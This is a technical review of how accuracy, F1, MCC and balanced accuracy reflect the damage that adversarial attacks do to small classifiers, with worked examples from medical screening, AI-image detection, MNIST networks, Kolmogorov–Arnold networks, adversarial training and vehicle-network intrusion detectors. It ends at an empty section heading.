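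Attacks often affect one class more than the other. A malware author has a reason to alter malicious files but not harmless ones. Even when an evaluator attacks every input, the attack may succeed more often on one class, as it did on meningiomas in Pagonis and colleagues' tests on brain scans.

Published results often leave out the information needed to detect this. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) surveyed results on 2,298 benchmark datasets and found no other type of score for 83% of the datasets that had accuracy results.

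### Every prediction in the majority class

An attacker could also run a targeted attack on all 1,000 records with "healthy" as the target. If it always succeeds, the classifier labels every ill patient healthy, and the ten false alarms are corrected. Accuracy is then 0.950, because 95% of the patients are healthy, and MCC is 0 by convention. This attack is the mildest of the three by accuracy but the worst by MCC.

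Blagec and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox". A classifier that always predicts the majority class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set, so that share is a useful baseline. In the screening example, an accuracy of 0.945 is slightly below the baseline of labelling everyone healthy.

MCC can change abruptly when nearly all predictions fall in one class. If the classifier finds one ill patient and raises no false alarms, MCC is 0.14, almost as high as when it finds five ill patients and raises ten false alarms. If its only positive prediction is a false alarm, MCC is −0.01. A difference of 0.15 between two attacked classifiers can therefore depend on one patient.

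### Reversed predictions

If an attack on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative inputs leaves only 20 correct predictions in each class, accuracy is 2% and MCC is −0.96. Random guessing would score higher on both, even though random guesses contain no information about the true classes and reversing the attacked classifier's predictions would make 98% of them correct.

Reversing every prediction isn't a practical defence, because it would also reverse the correct predictions on unaltered inputs, and the attacker could exploit this by leaving an input alone. If clean accuracy is 98% and the attacker alters a random half of the inputs, the classifier is right half of the time and MCC is 0. A strongly negative MCC therefore indicates severe damage, even though reversing the predictions would recover most of the labels.

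### An AI-image detector whose F1 score rose

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, attacked a 50-layer network that distinguishes AI-generated images from natural ones. The network is not a small classifier, but the study includes full confusion matrices, so MCC can be calculated. The test set had 8,000 images of each kind. The pixels were standardised, so ε = 0.01 allowed a change of about 0.6 grey levels and ε = 0.05 about 2.9.

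The study reports accuracy and the F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity (the share of positive inputs that the classifier labels positive) and precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct). The positive class is "natural".

| Attack | ε | AI images correct | Natural images correct | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.998 | 0.996 |
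| FGSM | 0.01 | 6.6% | 82.8% | 44.7% | 0.600 | −0.16 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 6.5% | 89.9% | 48.2% | 0.634 | −0.07 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 6.5% | 95.3% | 50.9% | 0.660 | 0.04 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.8% | 70.1% | 35.5% | 0.521 | −0.40 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 0.1% | 80.5% | 40.3% | 0.574 | −0.33 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0% | 81.2% | 40.6% | 0.577 | −0.32 |

As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 under FGSM, F1 rose from 0.5995 to 0.6597. Yumlembam and colleagues explain that the network increasingly predicted "natural", so it labelled more natural images correctly but missed almost all the AI-generated ones.

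A detector that called every image natural would score an F1 of 0.667 on this test set, so the attacked detector's F1 of 0.66 does not indicate moderate performance. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020), in *The MCC-F1 curve*, show that the F1 of an always-positive classifier depends only on the class sizes. The attacked detector's MCC of 0.04 shows more clearly that it could barely separate the classes.

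F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If "AI-generated" were the positive class, a reasonable choice for a detector of such images, F1 at ε = 0.05 would be 0.12 instead of 0.66, while accuracy and MCC would stay the same.

Accuracy and MCC also rose with ε, so replacing F1 doesn't remove the odd trend. The attacks cause it, since the strongest possible attack never gets weaker as ε grows. FGSM probably overshot, as the one-step attack on Inception v3 did. PGD used ten steps of ε/3, so its steps also grew with ε. PGD reduced the detector's accuracy to 35.5% at ε = 0.01, so the best attack at ε = 0.05 would reduce it to 35.5% or lower.

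The PGD results combine two of the patterns. At ε = 0.05, the detector labelled most images natural, and the 1,508 images it labelled AI-generated were in fact all natural. This partial reversal explains why MCC is further from zero under PGD than under FGSM.

A classifier can also predict a single class without any attack. Yumlembam and colleagues tested the same detector on 2,598 images of faces, 55% of them made by StyleGAN3, an image generator absent from the detector's training data. The detector labelled every image natural, which gave an accuracy of 45% and an F1 of 0.62. MCC is 0 by convention when all predictions fall in one class.

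F1 and MCC often disagree in ordinary comparisons too. In *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, Yao and Shepperd (2020) examined 4,017 pairs of results from eight studies that reported both scores for classifiers of faulty software. In 23% of the pairs, switching from F1 to MCC reversed which classifier did better. One reason is that F1 ignores true negatives. In their example, a classifier with 5 inputs in each cell of the confusion matrix has an F1 of 0.5 and an MCC of 0. Raising the true negatives to 85 leaves F1 at 0.5 but raises MCC to 0.44.

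### The argument for MCC

Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that MCC is the most informative single score for two-class predictions. Their main reason is that a high MCC requires good results in all parts of the confusion matrix. An identity makes this more precise:

MCC² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (precision + NPV − 1)

Specificity is the share of negative inputs that the classifier labels negative. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of the classifier's negative predictions that are correct. The first factor, called informedness, measures how well the classifier separates the true classes. The second factor measures how far a user can trust its predictions. If either factor is close to zero, so is MCC.

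Cao and colleagues give an example with 10 positive and 90 negative inputs. The classifier finds all the positives but also labels 30 negatives as positive, so only a quarter of its positive predictions are correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.83. Its MCC is only 0.41 because MCC also takes into account the share of positive predictions that are correct.

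### How the share of positives changes MCC

MCC depends on prevalence, the share of positives in the test set, even if the classifier's error rate within each class stays the same. In 2020, Qiuming Zhu disputed the claim that MCC is a balanced measure suitable for classes of very different sizes.

The objection can be tested with a formula that Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, derives in terms of error rates. Let P be the share of inputs that are positive and Q the share that the classifier labels positive. The covariance between the true and predicted classes is P(1 − P) times informedness, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

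MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[P(1 − P) / (Q(1 − Q))]

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. With classes of equal size, P and Q are both 0.5, so the square root is 1 and MCC is 0.80. With 5% positives, Q is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, the square root is 0.63, and MCC is 0.50.

| Share of positives | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
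| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The objection therefore describes MCC correctly, but the lower value isn't necessarily misleading. At a prevalence of 5%, two out of three positive predictions are false, and a clinic that has to follow up each one would want the score to reflect this. The lower value is misleading if the prevalence is an artifact of how someone assembled the test set.

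MCC depends on class balance, which matters when readers compare studies. Suppose an attack lowers both sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 80%. On a balanced test set, MCC falls from 0.80 to 0.60. On a set with 5% positives, it falls from 0.50 to 0.31. The attacked classifier therefore has a higher MCC on the balanced set than the intact classifier has on the other set. Comparing relative losses doesn't remove the effect of class balance, because they are 25% and 38% for the same change in error rates.

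To compare two test sets, an evaluator can compute sensitivity and specificity under attack from each confusion matrix and put both pairs into the formula with the same P. This isn't possible for a study that publishes only MCC. The conversion also assumes that the error rate within each class stays the same when prevalence changes, which may not be true if, for example, one test set contains only severe cases of an illness.

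Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman partly accepted this objection in 2021. They wrote that MCC may not be the best choice for comparing classifiers on different datasets or when a dataset's prevalence is unrepresentative, but they still recommended it as a standard measure for scientists in all fields.

### Lopsided predictions and the cost of errors

Ferrer objects to MCC even when every classifier uses the same test set. P is then fixed, but Q depends on the classifier, and the square root grows as Q approaches 0 or 1. For a given informedness above zero, MCC is therefore higher for the classifier with more lopsided predictions. In one example with 500 inputs in each class, a classifier that mislabels 125 from each class has an MCC of 0.50, while one that mislabels 250 from one class and none from the other has an MCC of 0.58. Ferrer argues that how often a classifier predicts a class is neither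 good nor bad in itself, so it shouldn't raise the score.

The second classifier's higher score is less arbitrary than this suggests. It misses half the examples of one class, but it is always right when it predicts that class. Its precision and NPV add up to 1.67, compared with 1.50 for the first classifier, so its predictions are more reliable on average. Whether that justifies a higher score depends on what the user needs.

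Attacks often make predictions lopsided, so the effect can be large. At ε = 0.05, FGSM made the image detector label 94% of the images natural, and the square root was 2.2. In the screening example with one ill patient found and no false alarms, informedness is only 0.02, but the square root is about 7, so the MCC is 0.14.

Ferrer recommends expected cost instead. The evaluator assigns a cost to each kind of error, adds up the costs of all the errors and divides by the number of inputs. A normalised version divides the result by the cost of the best constant prediction, so a value above 1 means that the classifier does worse than always giving the same answer. For the screening example:

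| | Equal costs | A missed patient costs ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 40 more ill patients missed | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 40 more false alarms | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Every patient labelled healthy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If missed patients and false alarms have equal weight, the score depends only on the total number of errors, as accuracy does. Weighting missed patients ten times as heavily makes the difference between the two kinds of error clear in the score.

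In *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (2022), Lovell, Capra and colleagues find the approach appealing in principle but note that costs are subjective and hard to set. A clinician and a patient may disagree about the cost of a missed diagnosis, and it is unclear what cost to assign to mistaking a handwritten 4 for a 9. However, an evaluator who doesn't state costs may still imply them by choosing a metric. Ferrer shows that accuracy treats all errors as equally costly, while balanced accuracy makes an error's cost inversely proportional to the size of its true class. In the screening example, balanced accuracy counts one missed patient as heavily as 19 false alarms.

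### The source of MCC's reputation

Lovell and colleagues also traced the claim that MCC is "generally regarded as a balanced measure" that works for classes of very different sizes to the first version of the Wikipedia article on MCC, from July 2007. Later editors added citations, but the cited papers do not make the claim. Lovell and colleagues conclude that it reflects the opinions of three anonymous editors and warn that people may come to accept it through repetition. Cao and colleagues repeat the claim in similar words.

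The origin of the phrase has little bearing on MCC's properties, which follow from its formula. But it does mean that an author who chooses MCC for an imbalanced test set needs a better justification than its reputation, such as that false alarms and missed cases both matter at the prevalence in the test set.

### Balanced accuracy on the same examples

Balanced accuracy detects the loss of the rare class almost as clearly as MCC does:

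| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.985 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 40 more ill patients missed | 0.945 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 40 more false alarms | 0.945 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Every patient labelled healthy | 0.950 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed predictions, equal classes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.96 |

Balanced accuracy equals 0.50 whenever a two-class classifier gives every input the same label, so that case needs no special convention. It doesn't change with prevalence if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which makes it better suited than MCC to comparing attacks across test sets with different class sizes. When the classes are equally common, as in the test of the image detector, it equals accuracy.

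Balanced accuracy can change little even when precision falls sharply. When the attack adds 40 false alarms, balanced accuracy falls only from 0.94 to 0.92, while precision falls from 82% to 47% and MCC from 0.85 to 0.63. A hospital with limited capacity for follow-up tests would learn more here from MCC or from precision itself.

F1 and MCC are almost equal in the first four rows because ill patients are rare and are the positive class. If "healthy" were the positive class, F1 would be 0.97 whether the classifier missed 40 more ill patients or labelled everyone healthy.

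All these scores are uncertain when the test set contains few positives. Lovell and colleagues stress that this uncertainty depends more on the number of examples of a rare class than on their share of the test set. If the attacked classifier finds 5 of 50 ill patients, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 4% to 21%, and adding thousands of healthy patients to the test set would not narrow it.

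## How much accuracy do small image classifiers lose?

A small convolutional network with ordinary training can lose almost all its accuracy on MNIST once ε reaches 0.30. The loss at smaller values of ε depends on the attack. Adversarial training can prevent most of the loss. The ten digits are about equally common in the MNIST test set, so accuracy summarizes the loss fairly, and MCC can be estimated from it.

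### A compact network on MNIST

Hummel and colleagues at Minot State University attacked their two-convolution network with FGSM and with 20-step PGD. The accuracies below are theirs, but the MCC values are estimates from the balanced-case formula (10A − 1)/9, where A is accuracy.

| ε | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Estimated MCC, FGSM | Estimated MCC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
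| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | −0.09 | −0.11 |

The estimates assume that the attacked network still predicts each digit about equally often.

The network's accuracy drops little under small perturbations, then falls quickly as ε grows. It falls below 50% near ε = 0.17 under FGSM and 0.13 under PGD, estimated by linear interpolation. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks is 28 percentage points at ε = 0.15, but only 0.1 points at 0.02 and 1.3 points at 0.30. Testing only the smallest and largest values of ε would therefore make the attacks appear about equally strong.

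PGD takes 20 steps of 0.01, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.20. The permitted range is 2ε wide, so PGD cannot cross all of it when ε exceeds 0.10. For a mid-grey pixel, PGD cannot reach a given end of this range from a third of the starting points at ε = 0.15, or from two thirds at ε = 0.30. More steps would be most likely to lower the results at ε = 0.15 and 0.20, because at 0.30 PGD already leaves almost no correct predictions.

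Hummel and colleagues repeated the PGD attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%. Accuracy therefore hardly depends on the start. However, different images may be classified correctly in each run, so counting only the images classified correctly in all five could give a lower figure.

These runs all used one trained network, and another network of the same general design can give quite different results. Inkawhich's network was 27.2% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.25, compared with an interpolated estimate of about 15% for the Minot State network.

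Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding the PGD images at ε = 0.15 to 16 grey levels before classifying them. This raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. If the levels are evenly spaced, a black pixel that the attack raised to 0.15 is rounded down to 0.133. Interpolating in the table gives a PGD accuracy of about 47% at ε = 0.133, so the rounding may have done little more than shrink the perturbation. At ε = 0.17, the same rounding would raise such a pixel to 0.2 and enlarge the perturbation.

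### Five networks on three datasets

In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) attacked five networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fully connected network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. LeNet, an early convolutional network, has layers of 6 and 16 filters. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are much larger networks designed for photographs.

Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.2, calculated as clean accuracy minus the published loss. The parameter counts are approximate and are based on the standard layer sizes for MNIST.

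| Network | Parameters | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 91% → 80% | 82% → 39% | 48% → 19% |
| Fully connected | 109,000 | 92% → 24% | 87% → 33% | 39% → 15% |
| Simple CNN | Not given | 96% → 12% | 89% → 25% | 61% → 18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 96% → 88% | 84% → 19% | 18% → 15% |
| VGG11 | 129 million | 96% → 92% | 87% → 27% | 50% → 19% |

On MNIST, the two largest networks kept the most accuracy, but LeNet, the smallest of the four networks whose size is known, kept almost as much. On Fashion-MNIST, LeNet and the fully connected network did best and MobileNetV2 did worst. In their discussion, Zarras et al. describe the fully connected network as the most damaged on MNIST, but their table shows that it lost 68 points while the simple CNN lost 84.

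The CIFAR-10 column is of little use for judging robustness. An ε of 0.2 is 51 grey levels, far more than the 8 levels common in tests on this dataset, and all five networks ended close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. MobileNetV2 lost just 3 points because its accuracy was only 18% before the attack.

The PGD attack used ε = 0.1 and 40 steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel at most 0.04 from its starting value. The simple CNN lost the most accuracy, as it did on MNIST under FGSM, and LeNet lost the least. The fully connected network did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, which is unsurprising given PGD's much smaller changes. VGG11 lost more accuracy under PGD than under FGSM despite the smaller changes, so its high accuracy under FGSM on MNIST probably overstates its robustness.

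Zarras et al. acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks to each network. They also used DeepFool, which has no fixed ε and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It severely reduced the performance of all five networks. The high scores under FGSM and PGD therefore depend on the settings of those attacks as well as on the networks.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The five networks differ in depth, training and input size, so their scores can't show the effect of any one design choice. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison, using pairs of networks matched by number of parameters.

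In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve, and each unit adds up the results:

yⱼ = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + φₙⱼ(xₙ)

Each φ is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The smallest fully connected KAN that Alter and colleagues tested has 64 hidden units, and its ordinary counterpart has 640. Both networks have about 508,000 parameters, because each curve in the KAN has ten. The argument for KANs is that simple, smooth curves may keep the output from changing sharply when the input changes slightly.

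Alter and colleagues tested fully connected Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) on MNIST and two similar greyscale datasets, with ε = 32/255 (0.125). The small and medium KANs were less robust to PGD and other iterative attacks than ordinary networks of the same size, while the largest KAN, with 36 million parameters, was more robust than its counterpart. However, the most effective of four attacks fooled every fully connected network on at least 98.7% of 5,000 test images.

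The convolutional versions differed more on MNIST:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 26 million | 99.23% | 68.20% | 0.74% |
| Small KAN | 27 million | 99.47% | 72.36% | 4.52% |
| Medium CNN | 54 million | 99.36% | 28.36% | 0.00% |
| Medium KAN | 59 million | 99.55% | 86.33% | 29.88% |
| Large CNN | 111 million | 99.49% | 55.87% | 0.01% |
| Large KAN | 121 million | 99.52% | 84.72% | 31.28% |

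The PGD attack used 40 steps of 0.01, enough to cross the whole permitted region. The medium and large KANs kept about 30% accuracy under it, while the ordinary CNNs of all sizes kept less than 1%. The KANs lost this advantage on harder images. With ε = 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of all six networks to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and to at most 0.09% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Later work gives KANs no clear advantage. Heiderich et al. (2025), in *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that KANs, like ordinary networks, are vulnerable on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, review several earlier comparisons with conflicting results. In one MNIST study, an ordinary fully connected network outperformed a KAN under both FGSM and PGD. In another, the ordinary network was the most robust under FGSM, but two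 KAN variants beat it under PGD.

### What adversarial training changes

The networks described so far had ordinary training, which lowers the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training instead lowers the average loss on the worst permitted version of each input, the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues formulated in 2017. A program approximates this by repeating three operations for each batch of images:

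1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, with the perturbations held fixed.
3. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

The second operation holds the perturbation fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If δ maximises the loss, the slope of that maximum with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss with δ held fixed. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the training step is approximate too.

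A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the weights change. Suppose x₁ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, while x₂ is 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones. Both inputs predict the class perfectly, so ordinary training that starts from zero weights gives both a positive weight.

With ε = 0.2, an attacker can reduce the first input's contribution to the margin from w₁ to 0.8w₁ and the second's from 0.1w₂ to −0.1w₂. Any positive weight on x₂ therefore raises the loss under attack, and a negative weight raises it more, so adversarial training drives w₂ to zero. If x₁ were sometimes wrong, x₂ would help classify unaltered inputs, and losing it would lower clean accuracy.

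Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network this way with ε = 0.3. The network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 hidden units, for a total of about 3.3 million parameters. Its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. The Minot State network's accuracy fell to 0.41% at the same ε under a weaker PGD attack.

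Part of this success is specific to MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in the trained network's first layer passed anything on, and that these acted as thresholds on single pixels. A threshold can erase a change of up to 0.3 to a black pixel because the digits are nearly pure black and white. The network's accuracy also fell sharply when ε slightly exceeded its training value.

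### How much capacity a robust network needs

Nearly a decade ago, Mądry and colleagues also tested whether a robust classifier needs a larger network. They started with a small MNIST network with 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each version with and without adversarial examples.

The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3 they predicted the same digit for every image. No attack can change the predictions of such a classifier, but its accuracy on the MNIST test set is at most 11.35%, the share of the most common digit, and its MCC is 0 by convention. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits.

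A robust classifier must give the same answer for every permitted perturbation of an image, which can require a more complicated decision boundary than separating the unperturbed images does. A network with few units may be unable to represent that boundary.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 grey levels, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network, a deep design with shortcuts between layers, with a version ten times as wide:

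| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Standard width | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

PGD training improved accuracy under attack by more than 40 points at either width, while widening the network improved it by less than 3 points. After PGD training, the wider network's main advantage was on unaltered images, where its accuracy was 8 points higher.

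### When FGSM training suddenly fails

Adversarial training with FGSM would require much less compute, but it had a poor reputation after Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had zero accuracy under PGD attacks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that FGSM training could work if each attack started at a random point in the permitted region and took a single step slightly longer than ε. After six minutes of training, a CIFAR-10 network reached about 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, similar to the results of much slower PGD training.

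Wong and colleagues also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden failure in which accuracy under PGD can drop to nearly zero within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They addressed it by running PGD on a few training images at regular intervals and stopping training when accuracy under PGD fell. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli later traced the failure in plots of decision boundaries.

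This failure also occurs in small networks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that even one filter can make the network strongly nonlinear near an input. FGSM's linear estimate is then inaccurate, so the training examples it produces are no longer close to the worst permitted ones. The paper also found that random starts do not reliably prevent the failure. A small classifier trained with FGSM therefore needs testing with PGD both during and after training.

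### Adversarial training in 2026

Meymani and Razavi-Far trained three KAN-based image classifiers with and without PGD examples. They generated the training examples with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and each batch combined the original images with their attacked versions. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under 50 PGD steps at the same ε, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
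|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | CIFAR-10 | 76.2% → 7.6% | 74.4% → 41.4% |
| KANICE | CIFAR-10 | 85.1% → 6.3% | 84.6% → 38.0% |
| PoolKANNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 85.8% → 2.4% | 85.3% → 54.6% |
| KAN-Mixers | SVHN | 94.5% → 24.9% | 95.7% → 68.9% |
| KANICE | SVHN | 93.4% → 37.9% | 93.9% → 51.0% |
| PoolKANNeXt | SVHN | 92.6% → 11.9% | 92.8% → 63.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD in every case. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on SVHN. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' standard-width network lost 13 points on CIFAR-10. Increasing PGD from 50 steps to 100 steps with three restarts lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by less than 1 point, so the attack had nearly stopped improving.

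Meymani and Razavi-Far's results call for some caution. Their ordinary networks kept 12% to 38% accuracy on SVHN, while none of Alter and colleagues' networks kept more than 0.09% at the same stated ε. The architectures differ, but the units of ε may also differ. Meymani and Razavi-Far standardise their images, and if they applied ε = 8/255 to the standardised values, the attack could change each pixel by only about 2 grey levels instead of 8.

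Testing with FGSM alone would have missed a large difference between two of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. At ε = 0.03, almost the same limit as 8/255, KANICE had 63.3% accuracy under FGSM and PoolKANNeXt had 64.0%. Under PGD, their accuracies differed by nearly 17 percentage points.

### Is a smaller network more fragile?

The evidence does not show that smaller networks are generally more fragile under ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that extra capacity alone gave some protection against one-step attacks, mostly at small ε. But Alter and colleagues' ordinarily trained CNNs, from smallest to largest, kept 68%, 28% and 56% accuracy under FGSM, and all failed under PGD. In tests by Zarras et al., LeNet kept more accuracy than a larger fully connected network on all three datasets.

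Comparisons between studies can even suggest that larger networks lose more accuracy. The Minot State network has about 1.2 million parameters if its layer sizes match Inkawhich's, and its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.125 is about 54% by interpolation. Alter and colleagues' smallest CNN is more than 20 times as large, and its accuracy at that ε was 0.74%. But they trained it for ten times as many epochs and attacked it with twice as many steps, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

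Training has a larger and more consistent effect than network size. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to show that their PGD-trained network, which has two hidden layers of 200 units and about 199,000 parameters, classifies 90.3% of MNIST images correctly under any perturbation up to ε = 0.1. The larger Minot State network, with ordinary training, had 75.14% accuracy at the same ε, and this is only an upper bound on its accuracy under worst-case perturbations.

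The claim has better support for adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed to learn at ε = 0.3. Even then, the minimum size a network needs depends on ε and the task, as Tjeng and colleagues' small network shows. To measure the effect of size, an experimenter would have to vary only the width of one design, train several networks at each width, and attack them all with the same strong version of PGD.

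## What do studies that report MCC under attack find?

Few studies of small classifiers report MCC after an attack. In industrial network security, where malicious traffic is rare and MCC would be useful, most studies don't test detectors under attack at all, according to the review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report MCC alongside accuracy or error counts. In the vehicle network study, some detectors' MCC fell almost to zero while their accuracy stayed near 95%. In the studies of foot ulcers and RNA, where the classes were about equally common, MCC gave little information beyond accuracy.

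### Intrusions in a vehicle network

A car's control units exchange short messages, called frames, over a shared line, the Controller Area Network (CAN). CAN doesn't verify the sender, so a device with access to the line can send false frames. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) trained five classifiers to detect such frames in ROAD, a dataset with more than 3.5 hours of traffic from a real car. A frame carries up to eight bytes of data, and these eight values, each from 0 to 255, are the classifiers' only inputs.

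One classifier is a neural network with 977 parameters, with four hidden layers of 16 units and a single output. The other four use decision trees, which classify a frame by comparing its bytes with a series of thresholds. One of these is a single decision tree. The random forest and "extra trees" models each combine many randomised trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

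Only 49,663 of the 1,551,508 frames are malicious, so a detector that always answers "benign" has an accuracy of 96.8% and an MCC of 0. On the unaltered test set, the decision tree missed 1,668 of 14,899 malicious frames (11%) and raised 941 false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.4% and an MCC of 0.908. The other tree models did about equally well. The neural network raised only 384 false alarms but missed 3,781 malicious frames (25%). Its accuracy was 99.1%, only 0.3 percentage points below the decision tree's, even though it missed more than twice as many malicious frames. Its MCC was 0.845.

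Hossain and Moriano attacked the classifiers with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. They set ε to 1 or 5 byte levels, clipped the altered bytes to the valid range and rounded them to whole numbers. They left each frame's identifier and length unchanged, so the altered frames were valid on the network. However, they don't claim that an altered malicious frame would still have its intended effect on the car.

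The attacks used only the neural network's gradients. A tree's output is constant between thresholds and has no useful gradient, so the tree models received the frames computed for the neural network. The results for the trees therefore measure resistance to a transfer attack, and an attack designed for trees might do more damage.

### MCC and missed frames under PGD

The table shows MCC before the attack and under PGD at ε = 5. Each row covers a set of recordings with one type of malicious frame: random data ("fuzzing"), a false maximum speed, or a false signal that turns the reverse lights off or on.

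| Recordings | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.990 → 0.638 | 0.989 → 0.812 | 0.992 → 0.995 | 0.990 → 0.742 | 0.978 → 0.990 |
| Speedometer | 0.962 → 0.638 | 0.960 → 0.660 | 0.961 → 0.887 | 0.956 → 0.630 | 0.855 → 0.863 |
| Lights off | 0.733 → 0.129 | 0.738 → 0.029 | 0.733 → 0.025 | 0.742 → 0.031 | 0.612 → 0.318 |
| Lights on | 0.930 → 0.022 | 0.930 → 0.037 | 0.930 → 0.487 | 0.930 → 0.054 | 0.797 → 0.578 |

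Most of the damage came from missed malicious frames. The next table gives the share of malicious frames that each model missed.

| Recordings | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0% → 31% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
| Speedometer | 3% → 45% | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
| Lights off | 43% → 95% | 44% → 99.7% | 43% → 99.7% | 43% → 99% | 63% → 86% |
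| Lights on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |

False alarms stayed below 2% of benign frames in every test.

Before the attack, the neural network had the lowest MCC on all four sets. Under PGD, it had the highest MCC on the two reverse-light sets and was a close second to extra trees on the other two. Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees offers the best balance, with a missed-frame rate "generally below 0.6". Their results support this for three of the four sets, but on the lights-off recordings extra trees missed nearly every malicious frame.

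The neural network's relative success is surprising, because it was the only model attacked with its own gradients. Those gradients may have been of little use to the attack. In every set of recordings, the network missed exactly as many frames under FGSM and BIM at ε = 5 as at ε = 1. That would happen if the gradient was zero for most malicious frames, in which case only PGD, with its random start, could alter those frames. Part of PGD's effect on the trees may therefore come from random changes that pushed bytes across thresholds. A random-noise control could test this, but Hossain and Moriano's tables do not include one.

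### Counts that do not match the MCC

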